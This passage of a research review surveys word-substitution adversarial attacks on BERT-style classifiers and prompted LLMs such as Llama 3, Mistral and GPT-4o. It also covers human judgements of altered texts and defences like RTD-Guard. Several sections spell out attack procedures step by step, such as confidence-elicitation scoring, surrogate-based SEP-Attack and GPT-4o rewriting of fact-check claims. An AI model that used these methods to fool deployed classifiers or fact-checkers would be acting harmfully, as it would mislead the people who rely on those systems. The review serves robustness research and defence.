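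Crowdworkers accepted 13% of PWWS's replacements in context, while the dictionary matched 20.2%, so the dictionary was no stricter than people were. For TextFooler, the dictionary does look too strict. Only about 4% of the candidates from counter-fitted vectors were synonyms in any sense, but workers accepted 24% of the words TextFooler inserted. Part of the gap exists because TextFooler's filters had already removed some of the worst candidates. The rest is probably due to acceptable words that WordNet does not list as synonyms.

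### Why the automatic filters miss bad replacements

Poor candidates would matter less if the constraints removed them. Chiang and Lee tested three common constraints, starting with the similarity between word vectors. They measured how well it separates right-sense synonyms from other types of replacement, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.980 against antonyms and at least 0.900 against random words, but only 0.627 against synonyms with the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, worse than chance, because a form such as "recommends" is often closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Requiring higher similarity therefore favours changes of word form, which are often ungrammatical.

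The sentence encoder was also poor at detecting replacements that weren't synonyms. Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words in each news text, using one type of replacement at a time, and measured similarity to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Attacks often set their minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower, and even random common words kept the average roughly above 0.80. Other encoders gave similar results.

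Hauser and colleagues, by contrast, found that the chance of people accepting a replacement rose strongly with both word and sentence similarity. The two findings are compatible because Hauser and colleagues' 400 replacements in context included many unrelated words, which similarity scores can detect, whereas Chiang and Lee's hardest cases were related words with the wrong meaning.

Much of TextFooler's published success also depends on how it applies the sentence filter. Hauser and colleagues found that its code, like its pseudocode, compares each new text with the previous altered version. When they compared each new text with the original instead, keeping the same thresholds, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

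To test the grammar check, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and put verbs into ungrammatical forms. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text, and LanguageTool found an average of 0.97 errors. It misses most wrong verb forms, which may be another reason why the grammar check removed so few attacks in the stricter TextFooler. Chiang and Lee noticed that the altered texts from that attack often contain such errors.

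### What readers notice

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest study of how people read altered texts. It ran nine attacks from the TextAttack library against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film and Yelp reviews of up to 50 words. The 378 adult participants first saw altered and original texts in a random mix. They labelled the sentiment, said whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it, and marked any words they thought were new. Later they saw altered texts beside their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived.

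Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. They suspected computer involvement in 21.4% of the originals and 60.3% of the altered texts. In the altered texts they suspected, they found 45% of the replaced words. When they knew how many words to look for, they found 52%.

| Attack | Correct sentiment label | Suspected as altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
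|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| Genetic algorithm, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |

Readers identified the correct sentiment in TextFooler's texts almost as often as in the originals, but they found most of the altered texts suspicious and gave them only middling scores for meaning. BAE's texts aroused less suspicion, yet readers labelled their sentiment only slightly more accurately than chance. How good an attack looks therefore depends on which of these qualities researchers measure.

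The table is not a fair test of joint search. To study how the number of changes affects readers, Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts equally across levels of change, from under 5% to 40% of words. This removes any advantage an attack would have from normally changing few words. The genetic algorithm's good results may also be partly due to its built-in cap, which limited changes to 20% of the words in each text. The overall suspicion rate is probably higher than it would be for typical attacks, which change fewer words, and participants knew that a computer had altered some of the texts.

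The design is still useful for studying the number of changes. As more words changed, participants grew more suspicious, found the texts less clear and thought that less of the original meaning had survived. But the number of changes did not affect how accurately they labelled the sentiment, probably because the unchanged words in a review still reveal the writer's opinion. A lower modification rate therefore makes a text less conspicuous but does not necessarily make its label more reliable. Mozes and colleagues also found that reviews seemed less natural as the share of replaced words rose, with a moderate correlation of −0.31.

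Dyrmishi and colleagues report two odd results on grammar: readers were more suspicious of texts without grammatical errors (73.0%) than of texts with them (44.6%), and they saw fewer errors as more words changed. An automatic checker found more errors as more words changed. Readers answered the question "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" means that they saw no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as a report of errors, correcting it would reverse both results. Until someone checks this, the study is weak evidence that grammar does not affect suspicion.

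### The words that people choose

When people play the attacker, they choose different words. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, analysed the film reviews from the earlier experiment in which 43 people tried to fool RoBERTa. They measured the distance between the counter-fitted vectors of each original word and its replacement. In successful attacks, the average distance was 0.52 for people, 0.58 for TextFooler, 0.66 for particle swarm and 0.70 for BAE. Only the genetic algorithm chose closer words, at 0.44. (TextFooler's own filter should keep the distance below 0.5, so the vectors here must differ from those the attack uses, and only the comparison between attacks is informative.)

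People also chose more common words than TextFooler did. On average, their replacements were a little over half as frequent in the victim model's training data as the original words, while TextFooler's were about a twelfth as frequent. Hauser and colleagues also found that TextFooler inserted rarer words on AG's News, where the median word it removed occurred 736 times in the training data and the median word it inserted occurred 18 times. Rare words help an attacker because the model has seen few examples of them, but readers are also more likely to notice them.

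The 2022 analysis includes only reviews that kept their sentiment, which excludes 42% of the human successes but only 7% of TextFooler's. The excluded reviews probably contained some of the least similar replacements, which may partly explain why people's choices look closer. Despite these closer word choices, judges in the original experiment found no significant difference in naturalness between the successful human attacks and any of the automated ones.

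### Newer judges, human and machine

Automatic scores and human judgments still disagree about recent attacks. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, ranked the words of a text by importance, used beam search to choose among replacements and deletions, and kept the successful version most similar to the original. They report success rates above 99% overall, but human annotators found that 7% of the sampled texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense.

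The sample came entirely from a fact-checking task, and 96% came from attacks on a model with adversarial training, so the 7% figure may not be typical. On that task and model, the average automatic similarity score was 0.84. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the language model's suggestions caused many of the changes in meaning and that deleting words caused much of the nonsense. Searching more broadly and then selecting for similarity could not make up for poor candidates and a poor similarity measure.

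Lewoniewski and colleagues, whose texts had scored 11% in the same competition, partly attribute the mismatch to text length. Their texts averaged six sentences, so a replacement can change the meaning of one sentence while most of the content survives and the score stays high. In fact-checking, that sentence may contain the claim.

Some researchers now use large language models as judges. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* compared one with two people on 150 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68 and 0.64 between the model and each person, and 0.63 between the two people. On these examples, the model's judgments matched each person's about as well as the two people's matched each other. The model is therefore a plausible substitute for a single annotator, though all three often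 disagreed with one another.

*perturber* (2026), a service that rewords prompts to test language models, used Llama 3.3 70B to judge 313 pairs of texts for sameness of meaning. Formatting changes scored the maximum of 1.00, while word-level changes scored 0.74. The paper also measures how many characters changed, because a judge could give high scores just by approving nearly identical texts. These rewordings were not chosen to cause model errors, so word changes can alter meaning even without an attack.

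A judge still needs a definition of validity. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive language models are to prompt wording, accepts any change that preserves the correct answer. This is close to checking whether readers still give a text its original label, a test that TextFooler's altered reviews usually passed. It is a looser standard than requiring the meaning to stay the same.

Among joint attacks, *LBA* reports that a language model rated its texts as easier to understand and closer in meaning to the originals than those of rival attacks. LBA starts from a text that already fools the victim model and repeatedly tries new synonyms at the changed positions, favouring positions where changes have often flipped the label. It can revise any of these substitutions later. But it also favours similarity, fluency, good grammar and fewer changes, any of which could explain the better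 ratings.

### Detecting replaced words by machine

A change that escapes a reader may still be easy for software to find. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, used ELECTRA, a language model that learned during pre-training to spot words that another model had replaced. Their detector works as follows:

1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
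3. It queries the victim with the original input and the masked version.
4. If the probability of the predicted label changes by more than about 0.3, it flags the text as an attack.

In one news text, TextFooler-style replacements turned "fraud squad chief" into "hoax battalion leiter", and the victim model classified the story as world news. After the detector masked most of that phrase, the model again classified the story correctly as science and technology.

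The table compares RTD-Guard with a detector that uses only GPT-2's perplexity. It gives the share of attacks each one detects when it wrongly flags 10% of ordinary texts. All the attacks targeted BERT.

| Attack | AG's News: perplexity | RTD-Guard | IMDB: perplexity | RTD-Guard | Yelp: perplexity | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 69.5% | 97.5% | 43.9% | 98.5% | 39.8% | 99.1% |
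| PWWS | 66.2% | 98.1% | 33.3% | 98.1% | 37.6% | 97.6% |
| BAE | 23.0% | 98.1% | 23.7% | 98.0% | 17.8% | 98.9% |
| Stricter TextFooler | 31.4% | 100% | 24.6% | 96.3% | 13.9% | 100% |

Perplexity found few of the stricter TextFooler's texts, and on Yelp it did little better than flagging texts at random. RTD-Guard found nearly all of them, but its final decision depends on how much the victim's confidence moves, so this result doesn't show that the texts look unnatural. Another detector in the comparison masks the words with the largest gradients, whether or not they look out of place, and found 96% to 100% of the same attack's texts. Both this detector and RTD-Guard probably benefit because an attack stops as soon as the label flips, which often leaves the prediction easy to flip back.

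A false-alarm rate of 10% is also too high for many uses. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, the detector would flag about 100 ordinary messages for each attack it catches. All four attacks in the test rank the words first, so the results do not show whether joint attacks are harder to detect.

Hauser and colleagues tried to correct the prediction instead of flagging the text. During training, they replaced up to 40% of the words in each text, the most important ones, with random neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors. This alone reduced TextFooler's success from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. When classifying a text, they also made eight copies, replaced 40% of the words in each at random (leaving stop words unchanged), and added up the model's outputs for the copies. With both steps, TextFooler's success fell to 3.9% on AG's News and 4.4% on Yelp, and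 accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one percentage point.

The random replacements work because a successful attack often depends on a few particular words, and changing other words, or those same words again, tends to undo it. But Hauser and colleagues ran the attacks on the model alone and applied the second step to the finished texts, so the attacker never saw the eight-copy system. They acknowledge that a real attacker would query the whole system. Zhu and colleagues likewise tested their detector on texts from an existing collection of attacks on an undefended BERT. An attacker who could query either defence might find texts that get past it by using more queries or making more changes.

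## Word substitutions against large language models

Most experiments so far attacked BERT or a closely related model, fine-tuned for a single task. People often prompt larger models instead of fine-tuning them, and commercial services may return only text, without the probabilities that TextFooler and most other attacks depend on. Word substitutions still fool these models, but success rates range from under 10% to nearly 100%. Much of that variation comes from differences in the attacks and test conditions.

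### Finding the important words by splitting the text

Belde and colleagues keep the two-stage design but try to find the important words with fewer queries. An earlier method, BinarySelect, deletes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal hurts the prediction more, and repeats until one word is left. Their hybrid method splits the text into N parts instead of two. Once a part has at most 10% of the text's words, the attack deletes those words one at a time.

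In a 216-word review with N = 3, three rounds of splitting narrow the search to 72, 24 and then 8 words. This takes nine queries, and deleting the last eight words one by one takes eight more, so the attack finds its first word with 17 queries instead of 216. It then tries the word's WordNet synonyms, keeps the most damaging one, and searches for the next word if the label has not changed. According to the pseudocode, these later searches use the text as altered so far, so the order in which words are chosen isn't entirely fixed at the start.

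The table shows the results on 1,000 IMDB reviews. DistilBERT and DeBERTa are relatives of BERT, and the other four models can generate text.

| Victim | Word-by-word deletion: success | Words changed | Queries | Hybrid, N = 3: success | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 99% | 7% | 425 | 98% | 8% | 392 |
| DeBERTa | 70% | 7% | 303 | 70% | 8% | 302 |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 12% | 593 | 98% | 11% | 475 |
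| GPT-Neo | 98% | 8% | 462 | 97% | 11% | 457 |
| T5 | 99% | 8% | 412 | 99% | 11% | 392 |
| Llama 3 | 98% | 7% | 430 | 100% | 10% | 427 |

Llama 3 was about as easy to fool as DistilBERT, a far smaller model. DeBERTa was the hardest to fool on IMDB, but on Yelp the word-by-word attack succeeded against it 95% of the time, so its resistance may be specific to IMDB.

The faster selection hardly helped against Llama 3. It saved three queries out of 430, and the share of words changed rose from 7% to 10%. The paper's headline saving of about 25% is relative to BinarySelect, which on IMDB needed more queries than word-by-word deletion against every model. Word-by-word deletion needs many queries at first but ranks the whole text, whereas splitting needs new queries for each further word. Splitting therefore saves queries mainly when an attack makes few changes. With at most three changes to a review,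 splitting into thirds needed 35 queries per success against DistilBERT, compared with 215 for word-by-word deletion, but it succeeded on 12% of reviews rather than 18%.

The near-perfect success rates also depend heavily on allowing unlimited changes. Against DistilBERT, word-by-word deletion succeeded on 18% of reviews with up to three changes, 27% with up to five, 56% with up to 15, and 99% with no limit. Belde and colleagues did not repeat this test on Llama 3. On AG's News, the unlimited attack succeeded against Llama 3 on 67% of stories and changed 28% of the words, or about 12 in a 43-word story. Nobody checked whether these texts kept their meaning, and WordNet often supplies synonyms for the wrong sense of a word.

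PWWS also uses WordNet but considers substitutes when it ranks the words, and it changed fewer words. On IMDB, it fooled DistilBERT every time and changed 5% of the words, but it needed 1,498 queries. Belde and colleagues ran PWWS only on DistilBERT and DeBERTa, so the comparison does not extend to Llama 3.

They also do not say whether they fine-tuned Llama 3 or only prompted it. It classified 96% of the AG's News stories correctly before the attack, while two other teams measured 62% and 82% for a prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. This gap suggests that they fine-tuned it. If they did, the 98% success rate applies to a large model turned into a classifier in much the same way as BERT, and prompted models may behave differently.

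### Asking the model how confident it is

An attacker who sees only text can ask the victim how sure it is and use the answer in place of a probability. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, tested this on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both prompted without fine-tuning. They used SST-2, AG's News and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The attack works as follows:

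1. A first prompt asks the model for several guesses at the answer, 20 for SST-2 and AG's News and six for StrategyQA.
2. A second prompt shows the model its guesses and asks it to rate its confidence in each as "Highest", "High", "Medium", "Low" or "Lowest".
3. The attack converts these ratings to numbers from 5 to 1 and adds them up for each label.
4. It picks up to five words at random and tries synonyms from the counter-fitted vectors for each. It keeps a substitution that lowers the score of the current label, and otherwise moves on to the next word.

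The score of label c is its share of the total points:

μ_c = α_c / Σⱼ αⱼ,

where α_c is the number of points for that label. (This is the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities.) On one reading of the paper, each label starts with 1 point, and each guess adds 1 plus its confidence rating. If the model guesses "yes" four times with high confidence and "no" twice with low confidence, "yes" has 1 + 4 × 5 = 21 points and "no" has 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, so the score for "yes" is 0.75. Now a synonym turns one of the "yes" guesses into another low-confidence "no". The score falls to 16/26, or about 0.62, although the final answer is still "yes".

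Formento and colleagues compared their attack with TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, two attacks that use only the model's final label. Both begin by changing many words until the model makes a mistake, then restore or replace words to bring the text closer to the original. The "self-prompted" attack in the table prompts the victim model to write the altered text.

| Victim and dataset | Accuracy before | Self-prompted: success | TextHoaxer: success | SSPAttack: success | Confidence attack: success |
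|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, SST-2 | 90.6% | 2.2% | 8.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3, AG's News | 61.6% | 0.3% | 19.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3, StrategyQA | 60.2% | 1.7% | 24.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 87.9% | 3.6% | 16.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral, AG's News | 66.0% | not reported | 26.4% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Mistral, StrategyQA | 59.9% | 1.2% | 26.2% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

The confidence attack did best in every row, although its lead over TextHoaxer against Mistral on SST-2 is about eight texts and could be chance. Altered texts had to score at least 0.84 in similarity to the original, and the attack's successful texts averaged between 0.88 and 0.93, much like TextHoaxer's. The confidence attack needed 11 to 43 queries per success, compared with 46 to 184 for TextHoaxer and 20 to 159 for SSPAttack, but the paper seems to count the two prompts as one query, so the actual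 number of calls may be twice as high.

The StrategyQA results are weak evidence of vulnerability. Llama 3 answered only 60% of these yes-or-no questions correctly, and random answers would be correct about half the time. If some of its answers were reliable and the rest were random, about 20% were reliable and 80% were random, with half of the random ones correct by chance. Two-thirds of its correct answers would then be due to chance, and almost any change might reverse them.

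On SST-2, where Llama 3 was accurate, the attack succeeded on 19.7% of the sentences, while the best two-stage attacks on fine-tuned BERT exceed 90%. This gap does not establish that Llama 3 is that much more robust, because the confidence attack changes at most five words, takes them in random order, and was never run on BERT. When Formento and colleagues first ranked the words by deleting each one and using the stated confidence as the score, success against Llama 3 on SST-2 rose to 28.3%. Ranking helped in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and it raised the queries per success by 35% to 62%. In a smaller test, trying 50 synonyms per word instead of 10 raised success on SST-2 from 20.0% to 32.6%.

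Formento and colleagues also attacked GPT-4o through OpenAI's commercial interface, apparently with about 100 texts from each dataset. The strongest version of their attack ranked the words, tried up to 50 synonyms for each, and could change up to 10 words on SST-2, 20 on AG's News and five on StrategyQA. It succeeded on 28.4%, 14.8% and 36.8% of the texts, respectively. On AG's News, even this version did worse than the basic attack did against Llama 3 and Mistral. GPT-4o classified 88% of the unaltered stories correctly, far more than the smaller models, so fewer of its predictions were probably borderline.

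### When the model's answer varies by itself

A generative model can give different answers to the same prompt, which a fine-tuned BERT classifier normally does not. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Formento and colleagues kept it near zero in their main tests but also ran the attack at 0.7, where the success rate rose from 38.3% to 78.4% against Mistral on AG's News and from 19.7% to 35.8% against Llama 3 on SST-2.

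Some of that increase probably comes from random errors rather than the substitutions. The attack stops at the first wrong answer, so a random error counts as a success. If a model misclassified an unaltered text 2% of the time, submitting it 40 times would produce at least one error 55% of the time. To separate the two effects, researchers could submit the unaltered text as often as the attack queries the model and subtract the resulting errors. They could also submit each successful text several times and count it only if the model usually misclassifies it.

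### Preparing the attack on smaller models

An attacker can avoid most queries to the victim model by building the altered texts on surrogate models and hoping that they fool the victim too. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used ALBERT, RoBERTa and two older kinds of network as surrogates. It still tries up to ten finished texts on the victim, and counts a success if any of them works.

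SEP-Attack ranks words by deleting them and measuring the effect on a weighted average of the surrogates. It then replaces words until the change to the text reaches 20%, above the permitted 15%. To get back within the limit, it restores original words one at a time, each time choosing the word that weakens the attack least. It repeats this process ten times for each of four sets of weights. Finally, it picks the ten texts that still do well on the surrogates after small further changes, on the theory that attacks easily disrupted by such changes are less likely to work on another model.

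The restoring step can undo early replacements, which makes this a looser form of two-stage attack. The comparison method in the table runs only TextFooler on the surrogates. The large language models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, all used with prompts.

| Victim | AG's News: TextFooler on surrogates | SEP-Attack | Yelp: TextFooler on surrogates | SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.7% | 58.8% | 27.5% | 93.0% |
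| Llama 3 8B | 10.3% | 38.7% | 9.1% | 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 41.6% | 16.8% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.8% | 32.3% | 16.3% | 64.4% |

These figures give the most useful comparison of BERT with larger models, because they come from the same attack and datasets. SEP-Attack succeeded 17 to 29 percentage points less often against the large models. But its surrogates, ALBERT and RoBERTa, are closely related to BERT, so texts that fool them are more likely to fool BERT than to fool a different kind of model. An attack prepared on surrogates more like Llama 3 might narrow the gap.

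The prompted models were still vulnerable on Yelp. They classified about 94% to 95% of the unaltered reviews correctly, so few of their correct answers could have been lucky guesses, yet altered texts built without access to the models fooled them about two-thirds of the time. Liu and colleagues also attacked two commercial sentiment services with 100 Yelp reviews, with success rates of 75.3% against Google's and 64.1% against Alibaba's.

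The experiments measured only the success rate, so it is unknown how many of these altered reviews kept their meaning. If the 15% limit refers to the share of words changed, the attack could replace about 22 words in a 150-word review.

SEP-Attack's lead over TextFooler probably comes mostly from repeatedly replacing and restoring words. Giving the surrogates random weights lowered the success rate against BERT on AG's News by only 1.5 points, and removing the final selection step lowered it by 0.4 points. With 500 texts, neither drop is distinguishable from chance.

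### Letting a language model write the altered text

When a language model rewrites a whole text, it selects the positions to change and their replacements in a single step. This is the fullest form of joint selection, and the changes can fit together because the model conditions on the whole text as it writes.

The self-prompted attack in the earlier table comes from *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu and colleagues, 2024), and Formento and colleagues ran its word-substitution version as a baseline. The attack instructs the victim model to replace words in a text with synonyms while keeping the meaning, and then has it classify the result. If the answer is still correct, the attack tries again, up to 20 times. It succeeded on at most 3.6% of texts, probably because the model does not learn from one attempt which changes brought it closer to an error. This low rate applies only to the word-substitution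 version, as Xu and colleagues also designed prompts for other kinds of changes.

Two other attacks sound similar but do not generate text jointly. In *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation*, Waghela, Sen and colleagues (2025) describe a method that alters words, sentences and paragraphs in context, but their implementation uses gradients to find influential words and replaces them with WordNet synonyms until the label changes. They tested it on BERT and older networks, and it reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 7.4% by changing 2.7% of the words. Both figures are lower than those published for BERT-Attack, but the two attacks may have been tested on different copies of BERT.

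LLM-Attack, from *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, uses a language model only in the second stage. After ranking the words, it asks ChatGLM for 15 synonyms that fit the sentence. It leaves names and pronouns alone, and the altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.9. The victim is BERT, but the experiment is useful here because it also ran TextFooler under the same constraints:

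| Attack | MR: success | IMDB: success | Yelp: success | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, usual constraints | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% | not tested | not tested |
| TextFooler, same constraints as LLM-Attack | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% | 78.3% | 56.5% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% | 89.1% | 13.0% |

ChatGLM's synonyms fooled BERT less often than TextFooler's word vectors did, but they were much harder to notice. Applying the readers' overall judgements to IMDB, TextFooler would keep the label and fool BERT on about 60% of the reviews, and LLM-Attack on about 48%. If the altered text must also escape suspicion, LLM-Attack would succeed on more reviews, about 47% compared with 33% for TextFooler. These are rough estimates, because the readers' percentages appear to come from only 92 judgements per attack. The difference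 in suspicion is too large to be chance, but the difference in labels is borderline.

### Rewriting compared with substitution

Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, come closest to comparing free rewriting with word substitution. They attacked fact-checking systems, which look up evidence for a political claim and then label it true or false. GPT-4o rewrote each claim, and in the full version a second copy of GPT-4o revised the instructions after every failed attempt. Each attack was limited to ten queries per claim. Every altered claim had to pass two similarity thresholds, a GPT-4o check that the main assertion was unchanged, and a fluency check.

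| Fact-checking system | TextFooler | GPT-4o, fixed instructions | GPT-4o, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL, built on Qwen2-VL-72B | 3.1% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact, built on GPT-4o-mini | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| Perplexity's Sonar | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |

Rewriting won by a wide margin. All attacks faced the same quality checks, but they had different access to the victim. The GPT-4o attack tried up to ten rewrites directly on the fact-checker, stopping when one worked. TextFooler needs probabilities, which these systems do not provide, so it ran on a RoBERTa surrogate, and its texts then had to transfer to the fact-checker.

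The version with fixed instructions also had direct access and could keep trying until the fact-checker made a mistake, so it does not separate the benefit of rewriting from the benefit of access, contrary to what Bethany and colleagues argue. TextFooler run on surrogates is also a weak baseline, since SEP-Attack did several times better from a similar starting point. A fairer test would let a substitution attack that needs only labels, such as TextHoaxer or SSPAttack, query the same fact-checkers ten times.

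The rewrites also look different from word substitutions. They were 28% to 54% longer than the original claims, so a reader who saw both versions would notice the change at once. But word substitutions usually raise perplexity, while the rewrites' perplexity was about half that of the originals or less. So a reader who saw only the rewrite might not notice that the claim had been changed, and a filter that looks for unlikely words would tend to miss it.

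It is less certain whether the rewrites preserved the claims' meaning. Successful rewrites often added words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". A claim that something might have happened can be true even if it did not happen, so the fact-checker's new answer may be correct in such cases. Bethany and colleagues set their similarity thresholds using human judgements of other rewritten claims, but did not have people rate the successful attacks.

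None of these experiments compares rewriting with substitution under equal conditions. LLM-Attack and TextFooler had the same constraints and access, but both replace single words. The confidence attack and the self-prompted attack were tested on the same models, but only the confidence attack used feedback to guide its changes. Bethany and colleagues applied the same checks and query limit to every attack but gave only the rewriting attack direct access.

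### Which models have been tested

| Model | How researchers used it | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-Neo, T5, Llama 3 | Fine-tuning likely for Llama 3 | Selection by deletion, then WordNet synonyms |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Fine-tuned and prompted | Finding a set of words, then replacing them |
| Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | Prompted | Confidence attack, label-only attacks, self-prompted attack, SEP-Attack |
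| GPT-3.5 | Prompted | SEP-Attack |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | Confidence attack, SSPAttack |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, GPT-4o-mini, Sonar | Inside fact-checking systems | Rewriting, and substitutions prepared on a surrogate |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not directly measure how 2026 models respond to word substitutions. None of them reasons at length before answering, as some newer models do. Such reasoning might help a model recover from an odd word, or it might give the word more chances to cause an error.

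There is even less evidence on joint search. None of these experiments ran full greedy search, beam search or SDM-Attack on a large language model, so none compared joint search with a ranking attack that used the same substitutes and constraints. Researchers could run this comparison on Llama 3 or another open model, whose probabilities they can read directly. So far, the finding that joint search changes fewer words comes from experiments on BERT and other small models.
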